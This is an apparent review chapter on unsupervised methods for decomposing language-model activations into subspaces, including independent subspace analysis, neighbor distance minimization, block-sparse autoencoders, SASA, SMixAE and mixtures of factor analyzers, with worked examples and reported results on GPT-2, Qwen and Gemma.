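Szabó and colleagues identified several kinds of source that meet the condition. One kind has a distribution that looks the same after any rotation, so all its projections have the same entropy and the two sides of the condition are equal. Elliptical distributions also qualify, because whitening makes them rotationally symmetric. In two dimensions, the distribution only has to look the same after a 90-degree rotation. *Separation Theorem for K-Independent Subspace Analysis with Sufficient Conditions*, a longer version that covers complex-valued signals, also shows this two-dimensional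 result.

Calendar concepts show how specific this condition is. Suppose the months are equally common and form twelve small, round clusters, evenly spaced on a circle. A 90-degree turn moves each month three places along, so the condition holds. The same turn doesn't map seven evenly spaced weekdays onto each other, and if their clusters are tight, the condition fails. When the days are projected onto a line through the centre and one of the days, the other six coincide in pairs, which leaves four clusters instead of seven and lowers the entropy by 0.59 nats. There are seven such lines, 25.7 degrees apart, and no two are perpendicular, so an orthogonal basis can include at most one. The projections onto the other six have less entropy than the condition allows. ICA followed by grouping may still find the weekday plane, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

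Póczos and colleagues add that nobody had proved the shortcut for general sources, although several algorithms used it successfully.

#### Grouping when the sizes are unknown

If the dimensions of the sources are known, one can try different groupings and compare the entropies of the resulting subspaces, but this takes a lot of computation. Póczos and colleagues developed a method for when the dimensions are unknown. They build a graph that links each pair of ICA components with a strength set by their estimated mutual information. A clustering algorithm called normalised cut then divides the graph into groups with strong links within them and weak links between them.

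They tested this on ten artificial sources with two to five dimensions each and 30 dimensions in total. Many of the sources were distributed over the shapes of letters or solid figures, so the results were easy to check by eye. The mixing was harder than in plain ISA because each observation also depended on earlier ones, and they had to remove that dependence first. The method recovered the sources from 30,000 samples without being given their dimensions.

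In a second test, the researchers used 4,800 computer-generated images of faces with six expressions. They compressed the data to 60 dimensions and searched for four subspaces, which mostly corresponded to mouths, eyebrows, face outlines and eyes. This is encouraging, but the researchers chose the number of subspaces themselves and judged the results by eye.

Pairwise links can also miss a group altogether. For example, three coordinates might each be +1 or −1, with a product that is always +1. Any two are independent, so the graph has no links, yet any two determine the third. Póczos and colleagues acknowledge such cases but found that pairwise methods work well on many practical problems. Theis's *Towards a general independent subspace analysis* handles unequal group sizes more generally, using irreducible subspaces, which can't be divided further into independent parts. Engels and colleagues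 use a similar idea to define a multidimensional feature.

### Neighbor distance minimization

In *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning*, Huang and Hahn (2025) searched for independent subspaces in language models. They based their method, neighbor distance minimization (NDM), on an argument about superposition.

Superposition works best for features that never occur together. For example, the previous token can't be both "the" and "Alice", so directions for different previous tokens can share a small subspace with little interference. But every token has both a previous token and a position in the text, so the model does better if it represents those two kinds of information in perpendicular subspaces. Huang and Hahn call a set of mutually exclusive features a group, and they expect each group to occupy its own subspace, perpendicular to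 the others.

They checked this in a toy network that compresses 40 features into 12 numbers and then reconstructs them. The features formed two groups of 20. On each input, each group had a 75% chance of having exactly one active feature and otherwise had none. After training, the network reconstructed all but 5.9% of the variance. Features from different groups were perpendicular, and each group occupied five dimensions.

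#### How the method works

NDM searches for such subspaces without being given the features. It learns an orthogonal matrix R, which rotates the activation space, and a list of subspace dimensions that add up to d, the dimension of the activation.

1. Divide the d coordinates into small subspaces of equal size, and start with R as the identity matrix.
2. Rotate a batch of activations with R and cut each one into its subspace parts.
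3. In each subspace separately, find the nearest neighbour of each part among a large sample of other activations.
4. Adjust R to reduce the average distance to these neighbours, while keeping it orthogonal.
5. After an initial period, pause at regular intervals to estimate the mutual information between every pair of subspaces, and divide it by the sum of their dimensions.
6. Merge the pairs with the highest values above a threshold, then continue training. Stop when no pair exceeds the threshold.

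Suppose an activation represents a weekday in one plane and an unrelated month in another. If R separates the planes correctly, the weekday plane contains seven clusters, and every point has a close neighbour even in a modest sample. A plane that takes one coordinate from the weekday and one from the month can contain up to 84 clusters, one for each weekday-month pair. This spreads the same sample more thinly, so the average distance to the nearest neighbour is larger.

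Merging is necessary because the initial subspaces may be too small for some groups. If two subspaces hold parts of the same group, no rotation can make them independent, and their mutual information stays high. Merging joins whole subspaces, so every final size is a multiple of the starting size. Huang and Hahn also tried starting with large subspaces and splitting them, but this took longer and didn't give better results in preliminary tests.

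#### The link to total correlation

Total correlation measures how much a set of variables depend on each other:

C(X₁, …, X_S) = Σ H(X_s) − H(X₁, …, X_S).

ISA minimises this same objective under a different name. As before, rotation leaves the last term fixed, so only the entropies of the separate subspaces matter. Nearest-neighbour distances can be used to estimate entropy, because points drawn from a concentrated, low-entropy distribution lie close together. Reducing these distances should therefore reduce the entropies, and so the total correlation. Szabó and colleagues mention earlier ISA methods based on nearest neighbours.

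NDM's loss is only approximately linked to total correlation, and Huang and Hahn call the link heuristic. The standard entropy estimate averages the logarithm of the distance and multiplies that average by the dimension of the subspace, while NDM only averages the distance. A change in R could therefore lower NDM's loss without lowering the total correlation. However, Huang and Hahn found that adding the logarithm didn't help in practice. Their estimates of mutual information between subspaces also fell considerably after training, so the simpler loss does seem to reduce dependence between subspaces.

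#### Results on toy models

In the toy network with 40 features, NDM started with six planes and ended with two six-dimensional subspaces, each of which depended almost entirely on a single group of features. It also found the right number of subspaces in a 12-dimensional network with four groups of 5, 15, 5 and 15 features. Before merging, pairs of planes from the same group had normalised mutual information of 0.55 and 0.49, while every other pair was below 0.03. Any threshold between 0.03 and 0.49 would have produced the same merges.

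In larger networks, with 160 features in 32 dimensions and 400 features in 64, the final subspaces were close to the true ones but not exact. Huang and Hahn attribute the errors mainly to the rotation getting stuck in poor local solutions. Even in the small networks, they had to restart parts of the rotation at random during training. The only toy networks they tested NDM on had clearly orthogonal groups, so these tests show whether the method can find orthogonal structure that exists, but not what it does when there is none.

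#### Tests on GPT-2 circuits

Nobody knows the true subspaces of a real language model, so Huang and Hahn used two circuits that earlier researchers had traced in GPT-2 small. One completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". The other completes "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a number above 32. For both circuits, researchers know roughly which information the model needs at which layer.

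The test uses activation patching. The researchers run the model on two prompts that differ in one piece of information, such as the order of the names. They replace the contents of one subspace in the first run with its contents from the second, and measure how much the output changes. If the subspaces match the variables in the circuit, nearly all the effect should come from replacing a single subspace.

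Huang and Hahn measured this concentration with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if every subspace has the same effect and approaches 1 if a single subspace has all the effect. They also calculated it after dividing each effect by the subspace's dimension and by its variance, because otherwise a method could score well by putting most of the information into one subspace with many dimensions or very large activations.

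The five tests covered the previous token, the subject's position at two layers, the subject's name and the starting year. NDM scored 0.71 on average. The best baseline scored 0.56. It used an adaptation of Engels and colleagues' method to get subspaces from clusters of SAE directions. Subspaces from PCA reached at most 0.38 and random ones 0.21.

| Method | Raw effect | Effect per dimension | Effect per unit of variance | Overall |
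|---|---|---|---|---|
| NDM | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.71 |
| Clustered SAE directions | 0.68 | 0.42 | 0.59 | 0.56 |
| Best PCA baseline | 0.42 | 0.28 | 0.42 | 0.38 |
| Random rotation | 0.35 | 0.13 | 0.14 | 0.21 |

NDM and the SAE clusters have nearly the same raw effect, and the clusters do better on two of the five tests. The clusters' effect is less concentrated after accounting for dimension, which suggests that they capture the right information in larger subspaces that probably hold other information too. NDM's advantage is therefore mainly that it isolates the information in a smaller space.

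In the clearest results, one subspace had a much larger effect than any other. For the previous token, replacing one 64-dimensional subspace changed the gap between the model's scores for the two names by 3.60, while no other subspace changed it by more than 0.03. For the starting year, one 64-dimensional subspace lowered the probability of a valid answer by 29.7 percentage points, and the next largest effect was 5.4 points. But the subject's name was spread over several subspaces, with a raw score of only 0.50.

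Huang and Hahn chose NDM's settings using these same five tests, so 0.71 is somewhat optimistic. NDM's lead doesn't depend on that choice, though, because 22 of the 24 settings they tried scored above 0.56. The text used for training matters more. At the best settings, the score fell from 0.71 to about 0.60 when they trained NDM on activations from OpenWebText instead of MiniPile, which is more varied but less like GPT-2's training data. A method that finds the model's natural subspaces would ideally be less sensitive to the sample.

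Patching can also mislead, because replacing part of an activation may produce a combination that never occurs naturally and trigger a pathway the model doesn't normally use. Huang and Hahn argue that the risk is low for NDM, since parts from independent subspaces can combine freely. That is reasonable to the extent that the subspaces are independent, but some mutual information remains between them.

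#### What the subspaces contain

Huang and Hahn also examined what each subspace encodes by collecting inputs whose activations point in nearly the same direction within it. NDM divided the 768-dimensional activation space after layer 4 of GPT-2 small into 11 subspaces of 32 to 128 dimensions. Five encoded the current token or the last few tokens in slightly different ways. Of the others, one encoded the previous token, one the position in the text, one the topic and one whether the current token had already appeared. Huang and Hahn found no clear meaning for the remaining two.

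The same kind of information usually appeared in the same subspace for different inputs, as one would expect of a variable. One exception was the repetition subspace, which encoded repetition only for fairly uncommon tokens and otherwise encoded the current token. Huang and Hahn suggest that the model may reuse the space when there is no repetition to encode, or that NDM may have mixed two subspaces.

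These units are much broader than the weekday plane. NDM started with 32-dimensional units in GPT-2, so it could not have isolated a plane. Weekdays presumably ended up with every other word in a subspace for the current token. Huang and Hahn suggest smaller starting units for future work.

#### Larger models

Huang and Hahn also tested NDM on two larger models, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Gemma-2-2B. No circuits in these models were known in comparable detail, so they used prompts that contradict facts the model learned in training. A prompt states that Max Planck won the Nobel Prize in Literature and later asks for the field of the prize. The model can copy "Literature" from the prompt or recall "Physics" from training.

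They then prepared two altered prompts. When both mentions of Planck are replaced with an invented name, the model has nothing to recall but can still copy. Replacing only the first mention prevents copying, because the name in the question no longer matches the name in the statement. If separate subspaces handle the two routes, patching a subspace should have an effect with only one of the altered prompts.

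At layer 11 of Qwen, the unpatched model copied the answer about 60% of the time. Patching one 256-dimensional subspace from the prompt with two invented names raised this to 100%. Patching the same subspace from the other altered prompt did not change how often the model recalled the true answer. A 64-dimensional subspace showed the reverse pattern, affecting copying but not recall. Gemma also had subspaces that affected only one route. With PCA or random subspaces, the two effects tended to rise and fall together.

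These results, averaged over more than 500 prompts per model, are good evidence that NDM separates parts of the activation with different functions. They are weaker evidence about what those parts contain because, as Huang and Hahn point out, a subspace could affect recall by holding either the remembered fact or the name the model uses to look it up. Huang and Hahn also tried several merging thresholds for each model and reported the best. NDM needs fairly little compute, about eight hours on a single H100 processor for one layer of either model.

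### More subspace dimensions than the activation has

ISA with an invertible A and NDM both divide the activation space into subspaces that don't overlap, so the dimensions of the subspaces must add up to d. GPT-2 small has 768 dimensions, so it fits at most 384 planes. Bhalla and colleagues' SAEs have tens of thousands of latents. Even if many of these are fragments of the same concepts, a few hundred planes probably couldn't represent all the distinct concepts.

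The limit applies to subspaces rather than individual features. A 64-dimensional subspace for the previous token can distinguish thousands of tokens, since only one is present at a time. If a model works with a few dozen broad variables, as Huang and Hahn's argument suggests, an orthogonal partition may have enough room for them. An independence criterion also tends to put related concepts in the same subspace. For example, Huang and Hahn expected NDM to merge a city's country with its continent, because the two are strongly dependent.

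In their toy networks, four groups of features were perpendicular in 12 dimensions. Ten dimensions were too few to keep all the groups perpendicular, so the network placed the two groups of 15 features in overlapping directions, and the share of variance it failed to reconstruct rose from 6.6% to 16.6%. No orthogonal partition can separate those two groups, so it has to merge them or divide their shared directions between subspaces.

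Groups can overlap even when there is enough room for them to be perpendicular. In the toy network with two groups, Huang and Hahn also varied how often each group was silent. When each was silent 75% of the time instead of 25%, the groups were no longer fully perpendicular. They occurred together so rarely that interference between them did little harm. In a language model, concepts such as tennis or weekdays are absent from far more than 75% of tokens, so there is even less benefit to keeping them perpendicular.

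Overlap between planes causes little interference in a large space. If two planes point in random directions in 768 dimensions, a contribution from one has on average 2/768, or 0.26%, of its squared length in the other. With 20 other concepts active, each with a contribution of length 1, the total interference in a given plane is about 5% of the squared length of one contribution. A model can therefore store thousands of planes in superposition.

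When the subspaces together have more dimensions than the activation, x = As has more unknowns than equations, and no fixed matrix W can recover the sources. For example, two planes through the origin in a three-dimensional space always share a line, and a contribution along that line could come from either plane. If both planes are active, infinitely many pairs of contributions add up to the same x, but if only one is active, almost every x lies in that plane alone. A method must therefore work out which few subspaces are active on each input, which a fixed rotation can't do.

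## How does a block-sparse autoencoder work?

A block-sparse autoencoder selects the active subspaces separately for each input. Its encoder computes candidate coordinates for every block, a selection rule sets most blocks to zero, and its decoder adds up the contributions of the remaining blocks. The rule compares block norms, so rotating the basis inside a block doesn't change which blocks it selects. The designs differ mainly in how they apply this rule and in the constraints they place on the dictionary.

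### The group lasso

One selection rule comes from the group lasso, which Yuan and Lin introduced in 2006 for regression. A single variable, such as a person's home region, may take up several columns of a data table, and dropping only some of those columns makes little sense. The group lasso treats the coefficients of each such group of columns as a vector and adds the lengths of these vectors to the loss, so the regression keeps or drops each group as a whole.

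In an autoencoder, the same penalty applies to the block norms. Take a single block whose directions are perpendicular and have length 1, and let u be the coordinates that reconstruct the input best when there is no penalty. With a penalty of strength θ, the best code z minimises

½‖u − z‖² + θ‖z‖.

Suppose first that z has a fixed length r. The penalty is then θr whatever direction z points in, and the error is smallest when z points the same way as u. That leaves only the length to choose, by minimising ½(‖u‖ − r)² + θr. The minimum is at r = ‖u‖ − θ, or at r = 0 if that number is negative. The best code is therefore

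sh_θ(u) = max(1 − θ/‖u‖, 0) u,

which is called the block soft-threshold. It shortens every block by θ and removes blocks that are no longer than θ.

The coordinates (3, 4) have length 5, so a threshold of 1 shrinks them to length 4, giving (2.4, 3.2). The coordinates (0.6, 0.8) have length 1, so the same threshold sets them to zero. An L1 penalty would instead subtract 1 from each coordinate separately, turning (3, 4) into (2, 3) and changing its angle.

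| Trial coordinates | Angle | After the block soft-threshold | After coordinate-wise shrinkage | Angle after coordinate-wise shrinkage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 4) | 53.1° | (2.4, 3.2) | (2, 3) | 56.3° |
| (1.2, 4) | 73.3° | (0.91, 3.04) | (0.2, 3) | 86.2° |
| (0.6, 0.8) | 53.1° | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | none |

The block soft-threshold never changes the angle of a block's vector. Coordinate-wise shrinkage, by contrast, rotates the vector (1.2, 4) by 12.9 degrees, about a quarter of the angle between neighbouring days on the weekday ring.

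For a whole dictionary, applying the threshold once gives the best code only if all the blocks are perpendicular. When they overlap, one block's trial coordinates include part of the others' contributions, so finding the best code takes repeated corrections.

In *Subspace Locally Competitive Algorithms*, Paiton, Shepard and colleagues (2020) built a network that makes these corrections. They trained it on 16-by-16-pixel patches of natural images, using 1,280 units in groups of four. The network first computes how well each unit's filter matches the patch. It then subtracts the part of each match already accounted for by other active units with similar filters, and applies the block soft-threshold to each group. It repeats the last two steps until the codes settle.

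Their loss also includes a penalty that keeps the filters in a group close to perpendicular. Without it, all four units could learn the same filter, and the group would have only one direction. After training, the filters in a group shared features such as orientation or position. When the researchers held a group's norm fixed and varied its direction, the decoded edges changed in phase, position, orientation, length or spatial frequency, depending on the group.

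This earlier work already had most of the components of a block-sparse autoencoder, including a dictionary with more directions than the input has dimensions. The main change since then is that an autoencoder replaces the repeated corrections with a single, faster pass through a learned encoder, which makes it practical to process hundreds of millions of activations.

The term "group-sparse" is also used for a different method. *Decomposing Multimodal Embedding Spaces with Group-Sparse Autoencoders* (Kaushik, Barch and Fanelli, 2026) applies the same kind of penalty across paired samples, such as an image and its caption, so that both use the same latents. Each latent still has a single direction.

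### Total length or number of blocks

The group lasso penalises the total length of the active blocks, whereas block sparsity limits only their number. As a result, the group lasso shrinks weaker concepts by a larger proportion. With a threshold of 1, a contribution of length 5 loses 20% of its length and one of length 1.5 loses 67%, even though both concepts are present.

A penalty of λ for each active block doesn't cause this shrinkage. For a block that is perpendicular to the others, switching it on reduces the loss if ½‖u‖² is greater than λ. With λ = ½, the cut-off is still a length of 1, but (3, 4) stays unchanged.

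The disadvantage is that the number of active blocks changes in jumps, so an optimiser has no slope to follow. With overlapping blocks, finding the best set can mean comparing a huge number of combinations. There are about 7 × 10⁵³ ways to choose 20 blocks out of 4,096, and no efficient method is known that always finds the best one. The group lasso avoids this difficulty when the dictionary is fixed, because its loss is then convex and any local minimum is also a global minimum.

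Fel and colleagues list three ways to approximate the block count: replacing it with the group lasso, picking blocks one at a time and subtracting what each explains, or computing all the blocks at once and keeping a fixed number with the largest norms. Their own designs use the first and third.

### A prior that leads to the block count

Fel and colleagues also give a statistical argument for counting blocks. They assume that each block is active with probability p, and that when a block is active, its b coordinates are equally likely to lie anywhere in a ball of radius R. This is a spike-and-slab prior, where the spike is the probability that a block is exactly zero and the slab is the uniform distribution over the ball. They also assume that the dictionary is known and that the noise is normally distributed with variance σ² in every direction.

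The goal is to find the code with the highest posterior density, meaning the one that best fits both the prior and the input.

1. An inactive block multiplies the prior by 1 − p.
2. An active block multiplies it by p/V, where V is the volume of the ball, because a uniform distribution over a volume V has density 1/V.
3. Switching on a block therefore adds log((1 − p)V/p) to the negative logarithm of the prior.
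4. The noise adds ‖x − zD‖²/(2σ²), plus a constant.
5. Multiplying everything by σ² gives the loss

½‖x − zD‖² + λ × (number of active blocks), with λ = σ² log((1 − p)V/p).

Since the slab is flat, the prior doesn't favour any position inside an active block, in keeping with the block model.

However, the formula for λ gives different answers in different units of length. Step 3 compares 1 − p, which is a probability, with p/V, which is a probability per unit of volume and so changes with the unit. The table shows what happens when only the unit changes, for a two-dimensional block that is active on 1% of inputs, with R = 1 and σ = 0.1.

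| Unit of length | R | σ | λ in that unit | Shortest contribution kept, in the original unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten times smaller | 10 | 1 | 10.3 | 0.45 |
| Original | 1 | 0.1 | 0.057 | 0.34 |
| Ten times larger | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.00011 | 0.15 |
| A hundred times larger | 0.01 | 0.001 | below zero | none, every block switches on |

In the last row, the penalty rewards using more blocks, although the activations and the prior are the same. Fel and colleagues also say that λ grows with the block dimension, so a larger block must reduce the reconstruction error more to offset its penalty. Whether λ grows also depends on the unit. With R = 1, the volume of the ball is 3.14 in two dimensions but 0.24 in sixteen, so λ falls.

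The argument can be repaired by comparing sets of active blocks instead of individual codes. For each set, one averages the fit over all the coordinates its blocks could have. If R is much larger than σ and the active blocks are perpendicular, the cost of a block becomes

λ = σ² log((1 − p)/p × V/(2πσ²)^(b/2)).

The new factor compares the volume the block can occupy with the volume over which noise blurs a point. The unit cancels, so in the example the shortest contribution kept is 0.41 in every row. The penalty now grows with b, as long as the block's range is large compared with the noise. If active blocks overlap, the penalty has another term that depends on how much they overlap. A penalty on the number of blocks is therefore a reasonable approximation under this prior, even though the original formula for its strength is wrong.

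The error has little effect on the autoencoders, because none of them uses this λ. The prior also treats blocks as independent, but real concepts often aren't. For example, weekdays and months tend to appear together in dates.

Fel and colleagues note that a prior density that falls off exponentially with the block norm instead gives a penalty on the sum of the norms, which is the group lasso. Hyvärinen and Hoyer's version of ISA used a prior of this form. On its own, this density has no spike at zero, so the problem with units doesn't arise.

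### Three block-sparse featurizers

Fel and colleagues call their autoencoders block-sparse featurizers (BSFs) and describe three designs. All three use a linear encoder and the block model's linear decoder, x̂ = zD, and allow negative codes. If codes had to be nonnegative, a block with two perpendicular directions could cover only a quarter of its plane, so the weekday ring would need several blocks.

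#### The Vanilla BSF

The Vanilla BSF is the closest to a TopK SAE. It processes an activation and updates its parameters as follows.

1. Rescale the activations so that their average length is √d, which is 27.7 for a model with 768 dimensions.
2. Multiply the activation by a learned matrix W and add a learned offset, which gives b trial coordinates for each of the G blocks.
3. Calculate the norm of each block.
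4. Keep the k blocks with the largest norms and set the others to zero. The coordinates of the selected blocks don't change.
5. Multiply the resulting code by D to get the reconstruction.
6. Adjust W, D and the offset to reduce the squared error.
7. If the squared entries of any decoder block add up to more than 1, scale that block back.

The last step limits the size of the decoder blocks, which is meant to keep the block norms comparable. Without this limit, the encoder could double a block's coordinates while the decoder halved its directions. The block's contribution would stay the same, but its norm would double, so it would rank in the top k more often.

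As Fel and colleagues write it, though, the limit is only an upper limit, so a block could still have small directions and large codes. The Vanilla loss has no term that penalizes this. The group lasso needs the upper limit because, without it, training could avoid the penalty by making the codes small and the directions large.

The directions in a Vanilla block don't have to be perpendicular either, so codes with the same norm can produce contributions of different lengths. Suppose two directions of equal length have a cosine similarity of 0.8. The codes (1, 1) and (1, −1) have the same norm, but the first produces a contribution three times as long. In such blocks, the length of the contribution z_g D_g is a safer measure of how strongly a concept is present than the norm of the code.

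#### The Grassmannian BSF

The Grassmannian BSF avoids both problems by requiring the directions in each block to have length 1 and to be perpendicular. Its name comes from the Grassmannian, the mathematical space whose points are subspaces of a given dimension. It also ties the encoder to the decoder, so the trial coordinates of block g are

z_g = γ x D_gᵀ.

This is the projection of the activation onto the block's subspace, scaled by γ. The block norm is γ times the length of that projection. Because γ is positive and the same for every block, selection keeps the k subspaces that capture the most of the activation. Training adjusts γ to correct the overall size of the reconstruction.

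Ordinary gradient steps would gradually make the directions in a block less perpendicular. The researchers correct this with QR decomposition, which replaces the directions with perpendicular ones of length 1 that span the same subspace. They found that doing this every 20 steps was enough.

Tying the encoder roughly halves the number of parameters, but it makes interference harder to remove. For example, suppose two blocks have one direction each, d₁ = (1, 0) and d₂ = (0.6, 0.8). If the input is d₂, a tied encoder with γ = 1 gives the first block a coordinate of 0.6 instead of 0. A free encoder can compute that coordinate as the input's dot product with (1, −0.75), which gives 1 for d₁ and 0 for d₂. In a large dictionary, a free encoder can't cancel every overlap, but it can reduce those that matter most.

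#### Errors from selecting all blocks at once

Ranking all the blocks in a single pass can select the wrong ones. For example, suppose plane A contains the first two axes of a four-dimensional space and plane B contains the last two. Plane C lies halfway between them, spanned by (0.707, 0, 0.707, 0) and (0, 0.707, 0, 0.707). The input (3, 4, 1, 0) combines (3, 4) in A with (1, 0) in B.

With γ = 1, the block norms are 5 for A, 1 for B and 4 for C, so for k = 2 the Grassmannian rule selects A and C. Their contributions add up to (5, 6, 2, 2), which has a squared error of 13. Selecting A and B would have given no error. Plane C has a large norm only because it overlaps with A, so the reconstruction includes the same part of the input twice.

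Picking the blocks one at a time avoids the mistake. Subtracting A's contribution leaves only (0, 0, 1, 0), and B now has a norm of 1, compared with 0.71 for C.

The planes in this example overlap much more than the block model allows, and training tends to produce dictionaries in which such errors are rare. But the example shows why a guarantee for a method that selects blocks one at a time doesn't automatically apply to an autoencoder. Dalili and Mahdavi acknowledge this gap for SASA, whose recovery theorem covers only one concept at a time.

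#### The Group Lasso BSF

The Group Lasso BSF uses the same free encoder as the Vanilla BSF but applies the block soft-threshold to each block. Each block has its own learned threshold θ_g, so some blocks can activate more easily than others. The loss is the squared error plus λ times the sum of the block norms.

The number of active blocks now varies with the input, so an image patch with many concepts can use more blocks than a plain one. But the researcher can't set the average number of active blocks directly. Fel and colleagues therefore apply the penalty only when the number of active blocks is above a target, which they describe as a practical device.

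The threshold also shortens every active block, and a free encoder can't fully undo this. Suppose the encoder makes the trial coordinates 25% too long to compensate for a threshold of 1. A contribution of length 4 then comes out right, since 5 − 1 = 4, but one of length 2 comes out as 1.5 and one of length 8 as 9.

#### Blocks that never activate

During training, a block outside the top k doesn't affect the reconstruction, so the squared error can't be used to improve it. A block that starts with unhelpful directions may therefore never activate, and researchers call such a block dead.

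Fel and colleagues address this partly through how they initialize W. In the Vanilla BSF, W starts as the transpose of D, scaled so that the block norms have a realistic size. They report that this initialization prevented most dead blocks even without a special loss.

An auxiliary loss also trains the k blocks ranked just below the selected ones. For each input, these blocks learn to reconstruct the residual, the part of the activation that the selected blocks did not reconstruct. This loss has a weight of 1/k.

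This helps blocks that narrowly miss selection. It does less for a block with a small norm on every input, because that block never gets into the second group of k either.

### SASA

Dalili and Mahdavi's subspace-aware sparse autoencoder (SASA) is similar to the Vanilla BSF. Its Top-s gate keeps the s blocks with the largest norms, just as the Vanilla BSF keeps k. Dalili and Mahdavi used 4,096 blocks for both GPT-2 and Mistral 7B. Each block had six directions for GPT-2, with 20 blocks active at a time, and eight directions for Mistral 7B, with 10 blocks active.

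In the Mistral version, the gate ranks blocks across a whole batch of tokens during training, so one token can use more blocks than another. After training, a fixed threshold on the block norm replaces the ranking, so that the blocks a token uses don't depend on the other tokens in its batch.

During training, SASA rescales every decoder direction to length 1. This fixes the scale exactly, whereas the Vanilla BSF only sets an upper limit. The directions in a block still don't have to be perpendicular. When Dalili and Mahdavi test how well a description predicts a block's activity, they measure the activity by the length of the block's contribution.

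#### The nuclear-norm penalty

SASA's main addition is a penalty that lets blocks use fewer dimensions than they have available. E_g is the part of the encoder that computes the coordinates of block g, so the product E_g D_g maps an activation to the block's contribution. The singular values of this product measure how much it scales each of a set of perpendicular directions, so a block that uses only two dimensions has only two nonzero singular values. The nuclear norm is the sum of these values, and SASA adds each block's nuclear norm, multiplied by λ, to its loss.

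The penalty lowers all the singular values and sets the smallest to zero, much as an L1 penalty does to codes. Rotating the basis within a block doesn't change the penalty, since E_g D_g is the same in every basis.

To see which directions survive, consider one direction of a concept and hold the selection of blocks fixed. Let v be the average squared size of the concept's contribution along that direction, and suppose the block passes on a fraction a of it. The loss for this direction is

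v(1 − a)² + λa,

which is smallest at a = 1 − λ/(2v). If v is no larger than λ/2, the best choice is a = 0 and the block drops the direction.

A single penalty strength may give common concepts too many dimensions and rare ones too few, because the average v includes inputs on which the concept is absent, while the penalty is the same however often a block is active. For example, a direction with an average squared size of 1 on the inputs where its concept appears has v = 0.5 if the concept appears on half of all inputs, and v = 0.01 if it appears on 1% of them. The common concept keeps the direction for any λ below 1, but the rare one loses it once λ reaches 0.02. Dalili and Mahdavi do not discuss this problem, but one way to correct it would be to weight each block's penalty by how often the block is active.

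The block size is still an upper limit on a block's dimensions, because the penalty can remove dimensions but not add them. The section on block size covers how many dimensions trained blocks use.

#### SASA's auxiliary loss

SASA also trains inactive parts of the dictionary on the residual, but it chooses them from coordinates that have been inactive on every token for the last 100 training steps on GPT-2, or the last 1,000 on Mistral. For each token, it takes the few hundred of these with the largest trial values and trains them to reconstruct what the active blocks missed. Unlike Fel and colleagues' version, this reaches blocks that never come close to being selected.

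The gate switches whole blocks on and off, so in practice a coordinate is dead only when its entire block is. The auxiliary loss, however, selects single coordinates from these dead blocks by their signed values, as if they were ordinary latents, so it may revive a block one direction at a time. Its effect therefore depends on the basis, unlike that of the gate and the nuclear norm, though this probably matters little once a block becomes active.

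| Design | Encoder | Which blocks stay active | Additions to the squared error, apart from the auxiliary loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vanilla BSF | Free | The k with the largest norms | None |
| Grassmannian BSF | Tied to the decoder | The k with the largest norms | None |
| Group Lasso BSF | Free | Those longer than their own threshold | Sum of block norms |
| SASA | Free | The s with the largest norms, per token or per batch | Nuclear norm of each block |

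### SMixAE

Francel introduced SMixAE in 2026 to find manifolds in language models. It arrives at a similar structure through different steps, which Fel and colleagues describe.

1. A linear map with an offset turns the activation into a long vector.
2. A leaky ReLU leaves the positive entries of this vector alone and multiplies the negative ones by a small constant.
3. The model cuts the vector into parts, called experts.
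4. Each expert compresses its part into a few numbers, called its bottleneck.
5. The model keeps the experts whose bottlenecks have the largest norms across the batch.
6. Each selected expert expands its bottleneck again, and a decoder common to all experts turns the result into a contribution to the activation.

The bottleneck serves as the block coordinates, and its norm determines whether the expert is active. The main difference from a BSF is the leaky ReLU in the encoder. With a linear encoder and no offset, reversing a contribution reverses its coordinates, and the encoder treats every direction in the subspace the same way, but neither property holds in general with a leaky ReLU.

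Fel and colleagues removed the leaky ReLU and selected experts separately for each input, which improved recovery in their synthetic tests. They made both changes together, so we can't tell how much each one helped. A non-linear encoder can still help, because it can compute corrections for interference that a linear one can't.

### Mixtures of factor analyzers

*From Directions to Regions* (Shafran, Ronen and colleagues, 2026) also uses subspaces in place of single directions, but doesn't add them up. Its method, a mixture of factor analyzers (MFA), divides the activation space into regions, each with its own centre and subspace. In this model, an activation arises in three steps.

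1. Choose one region c, with probability π_c.
2. Start at the region's centre μ_c and add a random offset zW_c, where the rows of W_c span the region's subspace and the coordinates in z are independent and normally distributed.
3. Add a little independent noise to every coordinate of the activation.

Shafran and colleagues chose the initial centres using K-means, a standard clustering algorithm, then adjusted all the parameters by gradient descent to maximize the probability of the observed activations. They trained these models on 100 million activations each from Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B, with 1,000, 8,000 or 32,000 regions and ten dimensions per region. As in the block model, the basis inside each subspace is arbitrary.

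For a new activation, the model uses Bayes' rule to calculate the probability that each region produced it, which it calls the region's responsibility. It also estimates the coordinates the activation would have in each region. The reconstruction is the average

x̂ = Σ R_c (μ_c + z_c W_c),

where the responsibilities R_c add up to 1. This formula looks much like the block model's sum, but the weights have a different meaning. In a block model, two active blocks mean that two concepts are present. In an MFA, two regions with a responsibility of 0.5 each mean that the model can't tell which of them the activation came from.

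Suppose a weekday contributes (3, 0) to an activation and a train contributes (0, 4), giving (3, 4). A block dictionary with one block for each axis reconstructs this activation exactly. An MFA with one region along each axis, both centred at the origin, does not. Apart from a small correction for noise, the best fit is (3, 0) in the first region and (0, 4) in the second. The MFA's reconstruction is a weighted average of these two points, so it lies on the line between them, at least 2.4 from (3, 4).

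Fel and colleagues make the stronger claim that no weighted average of points from the separate subspaces can reach the sum. That isn't quite right, since the average of (6, 0) and (0, 8) is (3, 4). But an MFA can't use this solution, because it fits each region's coordinates to the activation as if no other region contributed. When Fel and colleagues added the contributions from an MFA's learned subspaces instead of averaging them, recovery in their synthetic test improved a great deal, so the subspaces themselves were useful.

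An MFA can also handle the example by having a separate region for sentences about weekdays and trains, but this doesn't scale. With 1,000 concepts and four present at a time, there are about 41 billion possible combinations. A block dictionary needs only 1,000 blocks to represent them all. Real text uses far fewer combinations, and 32,000 regions may cover the most common ones reasonably well, but each region then has to represent many combinations.

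Fel and colleagues find the same limitation in subspace clustering, an older set of methods that assign each point to exactly one subspace. They describe an MFA as the special case of their model in which only one block is active. Unlike a block, an MFA region has a centre away from the origin. This suits activations that form separate clusters, for example around particular words, and lets a region describe a ring in two dimensions even when the ring's plane does not pass through the origin.

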